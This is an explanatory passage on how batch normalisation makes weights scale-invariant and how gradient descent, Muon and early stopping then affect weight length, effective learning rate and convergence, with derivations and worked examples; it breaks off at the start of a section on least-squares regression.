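# Batch normalisation, scale-invariant weights and early stopping in gradient descent

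## What are batch normalisation, scale invariance and early stopping?

Batch normalisation is a component of neural networks that rescales the signals inside the network during training. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced it in *Batch Normalization*, and within three years most deep learning models used it by default. As a side effect, it makes some of the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets, scale-invariant. If batch normalisation follows a unit, changing the length of the vector of weights feeding that unit, but not its direction, leaves the network's outputs the same. Early stopping is the older practice of halting training before it has run its course, because a network that trains for too long may get worse on new data.

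Batch normalisation, scale invariance and early stopping are all relevant to generalisation, which is how well a trained network performs on data outside its training set. A modern network can fit its training data in many ways, and the solution it reaches depends on how training changes the weights and when training stops. Tomaso Poggio and colleagues argued in 2018 that stopping early is equivalent to regularisation, a deliberate preference for simpler solutions. To judge that argument, we need some definitions and then the equations of motion for scale-invariant weights.

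### Gradient descent and the choice among solutions

Training means choosing the parameters of a network, collected in a vector $\theta$, so as to make a loss $L(\theta)$ small. The loss measures how far the network's outputs on the training examples lie from the correct answers. Gradient descent starts from random parameters and repeats the step

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t).$$

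The gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the learning rate $\eta$ scales the step. *An overview of gradient descent optimization algorithms* (Ruder, 2016) classifies the variants by how much data each step uses. Full-batch gradient descent uses the whole training set. Mini-batch gradient descent uses a small sample, commonly 50 to 256 examples. People usually call this stochastic gradient descent (SGD), although strictly SGD uses one example per step. One pass through the training set is an epoch.

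Theorists often let $\eta$ shrink towards zero while the number of steps grows to match. This gives a differential equation, $d\theta/dt = -\nabla L(\theta)$, called gradient flow. Many results in this area concern gradient flow because it is often easier to analyse (Vardi, 2022, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*).

An overparameterised model has enough parameters to fit its training data in many different ways. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed how flexible such a model can be. They trained a small version of the Inception image network, with 1,649,402 parameters, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training images in ten classes. Without explicit regularisation, the network correctly labelled every training image and 85.75% of the test images. When they replaced the training labels with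 random ones, the same network again fitted every training image, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what random guessing would achieve.

So the capacity to fit the data cannot explain the good test accuracy. Explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights added to the loss, does not explain it either, because adding one raised test accuracy only from 85.75% to 86.03%. The remaining explanation is implicit regularisation, a preference for some fitting solutions over others that comes from the training procedure rather than a penalty. *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014) suggested that it might also explain why test error kept falling as networks grew beyond the size needed to fit their training set.

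A two-parameter example shows the effect. Suppose training requires only that $w_1 + w_2 = 2$, with a squared loss. Every point on that line fits perfectly. The gradient is always a multiple of $(1,1)$, so gradient descent from $(0,0)$ moves along the diagonal and ends at $(1,1)$. From $(3,0)$ it ends at $(2.5, -0.5)$. In both cases it reaches the solution nearest its starting point, even though the loss has no term for distance. Vardi states the general result for linear regression, that gradient flow converges to the minimum closest to where it started. Deep networks are much harder to analyse, and *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) still describes rigorous analysis as generally limited to simple settings, such as shallow or linear networks.

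For classification, the usual way to compare fitting solutions is the margin. Take two classes with labels $y = \pm 1$ and a linear classifier that predicts the sign of $w^\top x$. Its margin on example $i$ is

$$\frac{y_i\, w^\top x_i}{\|w\|},$$

which is positive when the prediction is right and then equals the distance from $x_i$ to the decision boundary. The division matters because doubling $w$ doubles $y_i w^\top x_i$ and leaves the boundary where it was. The margin of the whole classifier is the smallest of these numbers over the training set, and the maximum-margin classifier is the one that makes that smallest number as large as possible. Equivalently, it is the shortest $w$ with $y_i w^\top x_i \ge 1$ for every $i$. For other models the definition keeps the same form: the label times the output, after dividing out the scale of the model. There is more than one way to measure that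 scale, and with batch normalisation the choice will matter.

### Early stopping

Error on the training set usually keeps falling as training goes on, while error on new data may fall and then rise again. Early stopping is an attempt to end training when the error on new data starts to rise. In the textbook recipe, which Prechelt describes in *Early Stopping*, you set aside part of the training data, say a third, as a validation set and train on the rest. You measure the validation error every few epochs, stop as soon as it is higher than at the previous check, and keep the weights from that previous check.

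Real validation error curves are too bumpy for the textbook rule of stopping when the error first rises. In one of Prechelt's examples, a small network trained on a dataset of glass samples, the validation error passed through 16 local minima before severe overfitting began at about epoch 400. The best point was epoch 205, long after the textbook rule would have stopped training. Over 1,296 training runs, Prechelt found that slower stopping rules improved generalisation by about 4% on average but took about four times as long.

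The common compromise is a patience rule, which halts training once the validation score has failed to improve for a set number of consecutive epochs. The user then keeps the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) that scored best. In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) follow Prechelt in distinguishing the epoch at which training ends from the epoch that supplies the weights. Keras' *EarlyStopping*, a widely used implementation, does not restore the best weights by default, so a user who leaves the settings alone keeps the weights from the last epoch.

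The choice of validation score matters too. Apicella and colleagues compared several losses and accuracy measures on 26 tabular datasets and two image datasets. No score was best everywhere, and in several settings the ranking changed substantially when the score was also used to decide when to stop training, not just to pick a checkpoint after a full run. In practice, the stopping time, which is the number of steps after which training halts, depends on the validation data and the stopping rule, but theory mostly treats it as fixed in advance.

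A network reaches zero training error when it labels every training example correctly. Checking this requires no validation set, and it may happen before or after validation error is lowest. A common loss for two classes is the logistic loss, the average of $\log(1 + e^{-y_i f(x_i)})$, where $f(x_i)$ is the model's output. Vardi points out that for a linear classifier on separable data, this loss is positive for every weight vector $w$ and approaches zero only as $\|w\|$ tends to infinity. Gradient descent therefore keeps changing the weights after training error reaches zero, so a run halted then has still stopped early compared with its limit.

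Zhang and colleagues found that early stopping could improve generalisation when other regularisers were absent, but that it did not necessarily help on CIFAR-10. The theory is strongest for linear least squares, where early stopping acts much like ridge regression, which penalises the squared length of $w$.

### The batch normalisation transform

Consider one unit of a network. For each of the $B$ examples in a mini-batch it receives an input vector $x_b$ and computes $z_b = w^\top x_b$. Batch normalisation takes the mean and variance of these numbers over the mini-batch,

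$$\mu = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} z_b, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}(z_b - \mu)^2,$$

and replaces each $z_b$ with

$$\mathrm{BN}(z_b) = \gamma\,\frac{z_b - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta .$$

The fraction has mean 0 and variance 1 over the mini-batch. Each unit has its own trainable scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$. Ioffe and Szegedy included them so that the layer would lose no expressive power, since setting $\gamma = \sigma$ and $\beta = \mu$ gives back the original $z_b$. They put the transform just before the unit's nonlinearity, which in many networks is the ReLU function $\max(0, z)$. They also dropped the constant that units normally add to $w^\top x$, because subtracting $\mu$ would cancel it. In a convolutional layer, where a filter (a small set of weights) slides across the image, the mean and variance are computed over all positions and all examples, and each filter has one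 $\gamma$ and one $\beta$.

Now multiply $w$ by some $c > 0$. Each $z_b$ becomes $c z_b$, so the mean becomes $c\mu$ and the standard deviation $c\sigma$, and

$$\mathrm{BN}\big((cw)^\top x_b\big) = \gamma\,\frac{c z_b - c\mu}{c\sigma} + \beta = \mathrm{BN}\big(w^\top x_b\big).$$

If a unit computes 1 and 3 on a batch of two, then $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 1$, and the normalised values are $-1$ and $1$. Doubling the weights makes it compute 2 and 6, so $\mu = 4$ and $\sigma = 2$, and the normalised values stay the same. (A negative $c$ would flip their signs, because $\sigma$ is always positive.) The identity holds only if $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are recomputed when the weights change, as they are during training. In a finished network, the user replaces them with fixed averages over the training data, so that the output for one input does not depend on the others in the batch. Rescaling $w$ then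 changes the output unless the user recomputes the averages.

Arora, Li and Lyu (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization*, call $w$ scale-invariant if the loss satisfies $L(cw, \theta') = L(w, \theta')$ for every $c > 0$, where $\theta'$ stands for all the other parameters. This makes it natural to split $w$ into its length $\|w\|$ and its direction $w/\|w\|$. *Norm matters* (2018) calls the direction the key feature of such a vector. The length still matters because it sets how fast the direction turns, through the effective learning rate defined in the next section.

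The transform also has a form that shows what it does to the data. Write $\bar{x}$ for the mean of the inputs $x_b$ and $\Sigma$ for their covariance matrix. Then $\sigma = \sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}$, and

$$\mathrm{BN}(w^\top x) = \gamma\,\frac{w^\top (x - \bar{x})}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}} + \beta .$$

The denominator is a length of $w$ that gives most weight to the directions in which the inputs vary most: the data-weighted norm.

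### Which parameters are scale-invariant, and how exactly

Each row of a weight matrix that feeds a batch normalisation layer is scale-invariant, and so is each filter of a normalised convolutional layer. Each row can be rescaled independently, so doubling one and halving the next leaves the network's function unchanged. The last layer's weights are normally not scale-invariant, because no normalisation follows them and doubling them doubles the network's output. The scales $\gamma$ and shifts $\beta$ are generally not scale-invariant either, but Arora and colleagues note an exception for ReLU networks. Because $\max(0, cz) = c\max(0, z)$ for $c > 0$, multiplying all the $\gamma$s and $\beta$s of an inner layer by $c$ multiplies that layer's output by $c$, and the next normalisation removes the factor. Those parameters are therefore scale-invariant when treated as a single vector.

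Other normalisers give coarser forms of scale invariance. Layer normalisation computes its mean and variance across the units of a layer for a single example, and *Layer Normalization* (2016) shows that its output is unchanged when the entire weight matrix is rescaled. Rescaling a single row does change the output. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023) draw the same distinction between per-neuron and per-layer invariance in *Rotational Equilibrium*. In transformers, the networks behind current language models, scale invariance is only approximate. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) calls exact invariance a "strong idealisation" and lists biases, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and the unnormalised last layer among the things that break it.

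Even batch normalisation, as people actually run it, falls slightly short. If all the $z_b$ in a mini-batch are equal, then $\sigma = 0$ and the formula divides by zero. Ioffe and Szegedy therefore added a small constant $\epsilon$ to the variance, so that the denominator is $\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}$. Multiplying $w$ by $c$ now gives

$$\gamma\,\frac{c(z_b - \mu)}{\sqrt{c^2\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta = \gamma\,\frac{z_b - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon/c^2}} + \beta ,$$

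so rescaling the weights by $c$ has the same effect as replacing $\epsilon$ with $\epsilon/c^2$. Long weights make the constant irrelevant and short weights make it count.

*Mathematical Introduction to Deep Learning* (2023) derives the variance of the transformed values as $\gamma^2\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + \epsilon)$, whereas exact normalisation would give $\gamma^2$. With $\gamma = 1$ and the default $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ listed in R Documentation's *BatchNorm2D*, a unit with $\sigma = 1$ has an output standard deviation of 0.999995. Shrinking its weights by a factor of 100 reduces this to about 0.95, and shrinking them by a factor of 1,000 reduces it to about 0.30, as the output approaches the constant $\beta$. Arora and colleagues restore exact invariance by making the added term grow with the weights, which gives the denominator $\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w + \epsilon\|w\|^2}$. They consider the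 effect of a small $\epsilon$ negligible except in extreme cases, which seems right as long as nothing drives the weights towards zero.

One common ingredient of training does push in that direction. Weight decay shrinks the weights by a factor $1 - \eta\lambda$ at each step, in addition to the gradient step:

$$w_{t+1} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w_t - \eta\nabla L(w_t).$$

Under plain gradient descent, weight decay is equivalent to adding the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ to the loss, because the gradient of that penalty is $\lambda w$. Weight normalisation, despite the similar name, is a way of writing the weights as $w = g\,v/\|v\|$, a scale $g$ times a unit vector. Training updates both $g$ and $v$. The method normalises the weights without using the data, and $v$ is scale-invariant by construction.

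### The dispute over why batch normalisation works

Scale invariance was a side issue for Ioffe and Szegedy. They designed batch normalisation to reduce what they called internal covariate shift. As training changes the early layers of a network, the distribution of inputs to later layers changes too, and the later layers have to keep readjusting. Ioffe and Szegedy expected that holding the mean and variance of those inputs steady would speed up training, and training did speed up. An Inception network needed 31.0 million steps to reach 72.2% accuracy on the ImageNet image collection without batch normalisation, and 13.3 million with it. The paper's headline figure of 14 times fewer steps comes from a version that also had a five times higher learning rate, weaker weight decay and several other changes. But the original network could not have used that learning rate, because its parameters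 overflowed when Ioffe and Szegedy tried it.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested the explanation by training image networks on CIFAR-10 with random noise added after each batch normalisation layer. The noise's mean and variance changed at every step, which made the inputs to later layers less stable than in a network without normalisation. The noisy networks still trained almost as well as ordinary batch-normalised ones, and much better than unnormalised ones. The same amount of noise prevented an unnormalised network from training at all.

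They also defined internal covariate shift more broadly, as the change in a layer's gradient caused by updating the layers before it. By that measure, networks with batch normalisation had as much shift as those without, and often more. The noise experiment contradicts the 2015 account as Ioffe and Szegedy gave it, in terms of stable means and variances, though someone could still defend that account with a third definition.

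Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother, so that a gradient remains a good guide over a longer step. They measured this smoothing and proved bounds that support it. One bound limits the squared gradient with respect to a unit's values $z_b$ and contains the factor $\gamma^2/\sigma^2$. Since $\sigma$ is proportional to $\|w\|$, some of the smoothing comes only from the length of the weight vector. The bound also subtracts terms that remain when $\sigma = \gamma$, so the rest of the smoothing has a different source.

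Whichever explanation is right, scale invariance follows from the formula and holds at every step of training, up to the effect of $\epsilon$. The noisy networks were scale-invariant too, because the noise was applied after the division by $\sigma$, so rescaling $w$ still changed nothing. Santurkar and colleagues found comparable performance from variants that divide by other measures of the spread of the activations, and those variants are also scale-invariant. Since their experiments removed the stable distributions but kept scale invariance, it may be part of the reason batch normalisation helps, although none of these experiments isolated it.

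## How does gradient descent move weights whose length does not matter?

With all other parameters held fixed for now, the loss is a function $L(w)$ of one scale-invariant weight vector $w$, so $L(cw) = L(w)$ for every $c > 0$. This identity determines how a gradient step changes the length and direction of $w$. The derivation needs only calculus and Pythagoras' theorem, and it holds for any normaliser that makes $w$ scale-invariant.

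### The gradient at a scale-invariant weight vector

Moving $w$ straight outwards or inwards leaves the loss the same, so the gradient can have no component along $w$. To see this in symbols, differentiate both sides of $L(cw) = L(w)$ with respect to $c$ and set $c = 1$:

$$w^\top \nabla L(w) = 0.$$

The gradient is perpendicular to the weights. Differentiating the same identity with respect to $w$ gives $c\,\nabla L(cw) = \nabla L(w)$, so doubling the weights halves the gradient. The reason is geometric. The tip of a longer vector has to travel further to turn the vector through the same angle, so the loss changes less per unit of distance. Writing $u = w/\|w\|$ for the direction,

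$$\nabla L(w) = \frac{1}{\|w\|}\,\nabla L(u).$$

Both facts hold for each mini-batch, because batch normalisation makes the loss on each mini-batch scale-invariant. The random errors in a stochastic gradient are therefore also perpendicular to $w$. In a real network, the weight vector of each normalised unit or filter has its own length and its own gradient perpendicular to it.

### One step of gradient descent

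A gradient step adds $-\eta\nabla L(w_t)$ to $w_t$. The two are perpendicular, so they form the short sides of a right-angled triangle whose long side is $w_{t+1}$:

$$\|w_{t+1}\|^2 = \|w_t\|^2 + \eta^2\|\nabla L(w_t)\|^2 = \|w_t\|^2 + \frac{\eta^2}{\|w_t\|^2}\,\|\nabla L(u_t)\|^2 .$$

Every step with a non-zero gradient makes the weights longer. Nothing in plain gradient descent shortens them again, though weight decay does. For the direction, take the factor $\|w_t\|$ out of the update:

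$$w_{t+1} = \|w_t\|\left(u_t - \frac{\eta}{\|w_t\|^2}\,\nabla L(u_t)\right).$$

The new direction is the bracket rescaled to unit length. So the direction follows gradient descent on the unit sphere with step size $\eta/\|w_t\|^2$, which is the effective learning rate. One factor of $1/\|w\|$ comes from the smaller gradient. The other comes from the fact that a given displacement turns a longer vector through a smaller angle. The angle $\varphi_t$ of the turn satisfies

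$$\tan\varphi_t = \frac{\eta}{\|w_t\|^2}\,\|\nabla L(u_t)\| ,$$

so no single step can turn the weights by 90° or more, however large the learning rate.

*Norm matters* derived this step size for small $\eta$ and credited van Laarhoven with a similar result from 2017 that treated the length as constant during a step. Arora and colleagues proved the exact version. They also compared it with adaptive methods such as AdaGrad, which divide the learning rate by a running total of past gradients. In a normalised network, $\|w_t\|^2$ is the running total, with one for each weight vector rather than one for each coordinate as in AdaGrad.

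If the initial weights are multiplied by $C$ and the learning rate by $C^2$, the direction of the weights follows exactly the same path throughout training. Doubling the initial weights therefore has the same effect on the direction as dividing the learning rate by four. For this reason, Arora and colleagues advised researchers to report the scale of the initial weights along with the learning rate.

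If length matters only through the effective learning rate, you should be able to change the lengths and undo the effect by adjusting $\eta$. *Norm matters* tested this on CIFAR-10 with VGG11, an image network, with batch normalisation after every convolution. The first run used weight decay and recorded the length of every filter. A second run had no weight decay on those filters, so their lengths evolved differently, but at each step it multiplied each filter's learning rate by

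$$\frac{\|w\|^2}{\|w_{\text{decay}}\|^2},$$

where $w_{\text{decay}}$ is the same filter in the first run. This gave both runs the same effective learning rates, and their test accuracies were similar throughout training. In a third run, the learning rate stayed constant. Wherever the original schedule cut it by a factor of 10, the experimenters made the filters $\sqrt{10}$ times longer instead, and accuracy again followed the first run. This is one network on one dataset with one random seed, but it tests the prediction directly.

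### A worked example in the plane

Let $w$ have two coordinates, let $\theta$ be its angle from the positive horizontal axis, and let $L = 1 - \cos\theta$. The loss depends only on the direction of $w$ and has its minimum of zero when $w$ points along that axis. The gradient has size $|\sin\theta|/\|w\|$. Suppose $\eta = 1$ and $w$ starts at $(0, 1)$, with length 1 and $\theta = 90°$.

The first gradient is $(-1, 0)$, so the first step leads to $(1, 1)$. The squared length grows from 1 to 2 and the angle falls from 90° to 45°. At $(1,1)$ the gradient is $(-0.354, 0.354)$, so the second step leads to $(1.354, 0.646)$, with squared length 2.25 and angle 25.5°. As the angle shrinks, so does the gradient, and the squared length levels off at about 2.37.

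If the weights start at $(0, 10)$ with the same learning rate, the gradient has size 0.1 and the first step leads to $(0.1, 10)$, which turns the direction by only about 0.01 radian, or 0.57°. The network computes the same function at $(0,1)$ and $(0,10)$, but the run from $(0,10)$ takes about 150 steps to reach the angle that the run from $(0,1)$ reached in two.

Very short weights have the opposite problem, but growth corrects it. With a starting length of 0.1 and $\theta = 45°$, the effective learning rate is 100. The first step turns the direction by 89°, across the minimum to about 44° on the other side. It also stretches the weights to a length of about 7.1, which cuts the effective learning rate to 0.02, and the direction then moves smoothly towards the minimum. If we reset the length to 0.1 after every step, the direction would keep jumping from one side to the other and the loss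 would stay near 0.29.

### Why gradient flow keeps the length constant

Under gradient flow the weights obey $dw/dt = -\nabla L(w)$, so

$$\frac{d}{dt}\|w\|^2 = 2\,w^\top\frac{dw}{dt} = -2\,w^\top\nabla L(w) = 0 .$$

If the steps are infinitely small, the length of the weights stays at its initial value and the effective learning rate never changes. The length grows only because gradient descent takes finite steps. Each step follows a straight line tangent to the sphere of weights with the current length, so it ends slightly outside that sphere.

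We can also estimate how much growth disappears as the steps shrink. Over a run of full-batch gradient descent, the squared length gains $\sum_t \eta^2\|\nabla L(w_t)\|^2$. For small steps, each one lowers the loss by about $\eta\|\nabla L(w_t)\|^2$. Hence

$$\|w_T\|^2 - \|w_0\|^2 \approx \eta\,\big(L(w_0) - L(w_T)\big).$$

If only $w$ is trained, its squared length grows by about the learning rate times the fall in the loss. In the planar example, the run from length 10 should end with a squared length near 101, since the loss falls by 1. For the run from length 1, which takes much larger steps relative to its length, the estimate is 2 but the true value is 2.37.

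This estimate is for full-batch training. Mini-batch gradients do not all vanish at a minimum of the average loss unless that point also minimises the loss on every mini-batch. With mini-batches, the weights can therefore keep growing long after the loss has stopped falling.

### How fast the length grows

To get a simple growth law, suppose that the gradient on the unit sphere keeps a constant size, $\|\nabla L(u_t)\| = G$. This is a rough model of training in which mini-batch noise dominates. Squaring the equation for the squared length gives

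$$\|w_{t+1}\|^4 = \|w_t\|^4 + 2\eta^2G^2 + \frac{\eta^4G^4}{\|w_t\|^4} .$$

The last term shrinks as the weights grow, and over a whole run it adds only an amount proportional to $\log t$. Leaving it out,

$$\|w_t\|^4 = \|w_0\|^4 + 2\eta^2G^2t ,$$

so the length eventually grows as $t^{1/4}$. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* reaches the same law by treating the steps as continuous. Arora and colleagues proved one half of it without assuming a constant $G$. If the curvature of the loss on the unit sphere is bounded, then so is the gradient there, and $\|w_t\|^4$ can grow at most in proportion to $t$. The weights can grow more slowly than this, as they do in full-batch training when the gradient dies away.

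The effective learning rate under the growth law is

$$\frac{\eta}{\|w_t\|^2} = \frac{\eta}{\sqrt{\|w_0\|^4 + 2\eta^2G^2t}} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{1}{G\sqrt{2t}} .$$

The learning rate cancels. A larger $\eta$ lengthens the weights by just enough to offset itself, after a delay of roughly $\|w_0\|^4/(2\eta^2G^2)$ steps. With $G = 1$ and weights that start at length 1, the formula gives these values:

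| Learning rate | Effective learning rate at the start | Length after 10,000 steps | Effective learning rate after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.32 | 0.0058 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.77 | 0.0071 |
| 1 | 1 | 11.9 | 0.0071 |

The delay is 50 steps for a learning rate of 0.1 and 5,000 steps for 0.01, which is why the first row has not quite caught up. Early training still differs between the three runs, so they may end at different solutions.

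### Optimisers whose steps do not shrink

The $t^{1/4}$ law depends on steps that get smaller as the length of the weight matrix, $\|W\|$ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), grows. Some optimisers remove that dependence, including Muon, which is used to train the weight matrices of language models. Muon takes the gradient matrix (averaged over recent steps), keeps its singular vectors, and sets every non-zero singular value to 1. Multiplying the gradient by a positive number doesn't change the result, so the factor $1/\|W\|$ drops out and the update has a nearly fixed size.

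If each update has size $S$ and is perpendicular to the weights, Pythagoras' theorem gives

$$\|W_t\|^2 = \|W_0\|^2 + S^2t ,$$

and the length grows as $t^{1/2}$ instead of $t^{1/4}$. The effective learning rate changes form as well. Since the gradient no longer contributes a factor of $1/\|W\|$, it becomes $\eta/\|W\|$.

Late in training, the angle by which each step turns the weights falls as $t^{-1/2}$ under both SGD and Muon, even though the weights grow faster under Muon. When a step is perpendicular to the weights, the squared tangent of this angle equals the relative increase in squared length. Under the two growth laws, late steps therefore turn the weights by about $1/\sqrt{2t}$ radians with SGD and about $1/\sqrt{t}$ with Muon.

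A Muon update need not be perpendicular to the weights, even when the gradient is. For example, if $W$ is diagonal with entries 2 and 1, and the gradient is diagonal with entries 1 and $-2$, their inner product is $2 - 2 = 0$. Muon replaces the gradient's entries with 1 and $-1$, so the inner product with $W$ becomes $2 - 1 = 1$. The $t^{1/2}$ law holds only if the radial part of the update, which lies along $W$, is negligible.

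The length of the weights can grow faster when updates are not perpendicular to them. *MuonGS* (Glentis, Li and Hong, 2026) constructs a loss for which every Muon update points directly away from the origin, so the length grows in proportion to the number of steps $t$. This loss is not scale-invariant, so the example is a worst case for Muon in general rather than for scale-invariant weights. The paper also proposes subtracting the radial part of every update, and proves that with a constant learning rate the length then grows no faster than $t^{1/2}$.

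### How close to perpendicular are real updates?

*An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* checked whether the gradient was perpendicular to the weights in a small language model, nanoGPT, after 48,000 steps. It averaged the cosine of the angle between them over 24 weight matrices, where 0 means exactly perpendicular. The average was 0.0000 in a run with plain Muon and $-0.0003$ in a run with a modified version. With the Muon update in place of the gradient, the averages were $-0.0007$ and 0.0024. The paper describes this as a single sanity check, on one checkpoint and one batch of data, and as consistent with approximate scale invariance.

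These cosines are small, but the growth law holds only if they are small compared with the relative step size. A step of length $\rho\|W\|$ whose cosine with the weights is $c$ changes $\|W\|^2$ by a fraction $2c\rho + \rho^2$, and the law keeps only the second term. After 48,000 steps at a constant learning rate, the $t^{1/2}$ law implies $\rho \approx 0.0046$. A cosine of size 0.0007 then makes the neglected term about 30% as large as the one kept, and a cosine of 0.0024 makes the two about equal. The check therefore supports perpendicularity as an approximation but does not establish the growth law. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* itself leaves open whether scale invariance holds closely enough for the predicted rates to be accurate.

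*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) also measured a departure from orthogonality. In networks trained with weight decay, the alignment between weights and Muon updates was negative, and its magnitude fell with the learning rate.

In the most detailed test, Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2026, *Neural Dimensional Analysis*) computed the inner product of each type of weight matrix with its gradient, $\langle W, \nabla L\rangle$, in eight trained transformer designs with 124 million parameters. This is the rate at which the loss changes with $\log\|W\|$ as the matrix is scaled up. It should be exactly zero if the network normalises the matrix's output before anything else depends on its scale.

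All 54 predictions about which inner products would be zero were correct. Where the predicted value was zero, the measured value was at most $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$, the limit of numerical precision. In a design that normalises only the queries and keys of the attention layers, only the query and key matrices had perpendicular gradients. Two standard designs, Pre-LN and LLaMA-style, normalise the input to each block but not the output of its matrices. None of the matrices tested in these two designs was exactly scale-invariant, and their inner products ranged from 0.0035 to 0.026.

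For those two designs, the equations above are therefore only approximations.

### Convergence at any learning rate

The learning rate $\eta$ cancels in the growth law, which suggests that scale-invariant weights should tolerate almost any value of $\eta$. Arora and colleagues formalised this idea in two theorems. They split the parameters into the scale-invariant vectors, with learning rate $\eta_w$, and the rest, $\theta'$, with learning rate $\eta_g$. They measured progress by the gradient with every scale-invariant vector rescaled to unit length, because otherwise an optimiser could shrink the gradient just by making the weights longer.

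The theorems assume that

- the loss is bounded below and twice continuously differentiable wherever no scale-invariant vector is zero;
- its second derivatives are bounded when those vectors have unit length;
- $\eta_g$ is small enough for the curvature of the loss in $\theta'$;
- in the stochastic case, the noise in the gradient for $\theta'$ has bounded variance.

There is no condition on $\eta_w$ except that it is positive. For full-batch gradient descent with fixed learning rates, the smallest gradient seen in the first $T$ steps is at most of order

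$$T^{-1/2}\Big(\eta_w^2 + \eta_w^{-1/2} + (1+\eta_w)\,\eta_g^{-1/2}\Big).$$

The rate $T^{-1/2}$ is the same as for gradient descent with a well-chosen learning rate on all parameters.

The proof works like the planar example with short weights. While the effective learning rate is too high for the curvature, a step may raise the loss, but it also lengthens the weights. Once $\|w\|^2$ passes a threshold proportional to $\eta_w$, each step lowers the loss by at least $1/(2\eta_w)$ times the increase in squared length. The loss is bounded below, so the total growth in length is finite, and the effective learning rate stays above some positive value.

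For stochastic gradient descent, the smallest expected gradient falls as $T^{-1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors. $\eta_g$ must decay as $t^{-1/2}$, the usual schedule for a smooth non-convex loss, but $\eta_w$ can stay constant because the growing length of the weights lowers their effective learning rate. Since $\|w_t\|^4$ grows at most in proportion to $t$, this effective rate falls no faster than $t^{-1/2}$. A user can also decay $\eta_w$, but no faster than $t^{-1/2}$. If $\eta_w$ decays faster, the guarantee fails, because growth in length can only reduce the effective learning rate further.

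The bound has the same power of $T$ for any learning rate, but the constant in front depends on the learning rate. The full-batch bound contains $\eta_w^2$, which is 10,000 when $\eta_w = 100$, and $\eta_w^{-1/2}$, which is large when $\eta_w$ is tiny. The curvature bounds can also grow exponentially with the number of layers, and Arora and colleagues call their results for such networks "rather conceptual".

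The theorems require a smooth loss, so they cover networks with smooth activations such as softplus but not ReLU, which has a corner at zero. They also do not cover momentum, although Arora and colleagues note that the lengths still only increase with it. The theorems guarantee that training finds a point where the gradient is nearly zero, but they do not determine which such point it finds or how well the network will do on new data.

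### What happens when the length cannot grow

Arora and colleagues also experimented with a ReLU network that their theorems do not cover, a modified VGG image classifier. They trained it for 100 epochs without momentum, weight decay or a learning-rate schedule, at learning rates from 0.01 to 100. One set of runs used ordinary SGD. The other differed only in that they rescaled every scale-invariant vector to its previous length after each step, which stopped these weights from growing and held the effective learning rate constant.

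At small learning rates, such as 0.1, ordinary SGD and SGD with fixed weight lengths behaved alike. At large ones, ordinary SGD still brought the training loss to zero at every rate Arora and colleagues tried, while the fixed-length runs got stuck at a high loss. In these runs the remaining parameters had a learning rate of 0.1. When they used a single learning rate for all parameters, ordinary SGD with batch normalisation again reached zero training loss. The fixed-length network and a network without batch normalisation both failed at large rates, and in some cases the loss diverged.

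In *Training Scale-Invariant Neural Networks on the Sphere Can Happen in Three Regimes*, Kodryan, Lobacheva and colleagues (2022) made two image networks fully scale-invariant by freezing the last layer and the scales and shifts of batch normalisation. They then held the total length of the weights constant and trained for 1,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at many effective learning rates. At low rates the networks converged. At intermediate rates the loss fell and then fluctuated well above its minimum, a regime they call chaotic equilibrium. At high rates training diverged, and the networks did no better than guessing.

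A two-variable function shows where the first boundary comes from. For the scale-invariant loss $\alpha x^2/(x^2+y^2)$, Kodryan and colleagues proved that gradient descent with a fixed effective learning rate $\tilde\eta$ converges to zero if $\tilde\eta < 1/\alpha$. Above that threshold, the loss settles at

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\alpha - \frac{1}{\tilde\eta}\right).$$

For a sum of such functions, with a fixed total length, convergence requires $\tilde\eta < 1/\sum_i\alpha_i$. With three terms and $\alpha = 1, 2, 4$, the threshold is $1/7$, or about 0.143. In simulations, the loss converged with $\tilde\eta = 0.1$, levelled off at 0.2 and behaved erratically at 0.5. When the length is free to grow and a run starts above the threshold, the weights lengthen until the effective learning rate falls below it. This is how ordinary SGD could fit the data at a learning rate of 100.

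The learning rate still affected test accuracy even when ordinary SGD could fit the training data at many different rates. In the VGG experiments, ordinary SGD kept test accuracy above 75% across the whole range of learning rates, whereas accuracy in the fixed-length runs fell as the learning rate rose above 0.1. Arora and colleagues attributed this fall mainly to a failure to fit the training data. The ordinary runs all reached zero training loss, but different learning rates still led to solutions with different test accuracies, so the best accuracy required tuning.

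## What does normalisation change in least-squares regression?

The effect of normalisation is easier to isolate in linear regression with a squared loss than in a deep network, where many other things affect training. For linear regression, we can solve plain gradient descent exactly and compare it with gradient descent under normalisation. Normalisation can change how fast training reaches a best-fitting predictor and, when many predictors fit the data perfectly, which of them it reaches.

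### The normalised regression problem

Cai, Li and Shen (2019), in *A Quantitative Analysis of the Effect of Batch Normalization on Gradient Descent*, took inputs $x$ with mean zero and covariance matrix $H$, and real-valued targets $y$. Let $u$ be the weight vector whose predictions $x^\top u$ have the smallest mean squared error. Plain gradient descent on half the mean squared error obeys

$$w_{k+1} - u = (I - \eta H)(w_k - u).$$

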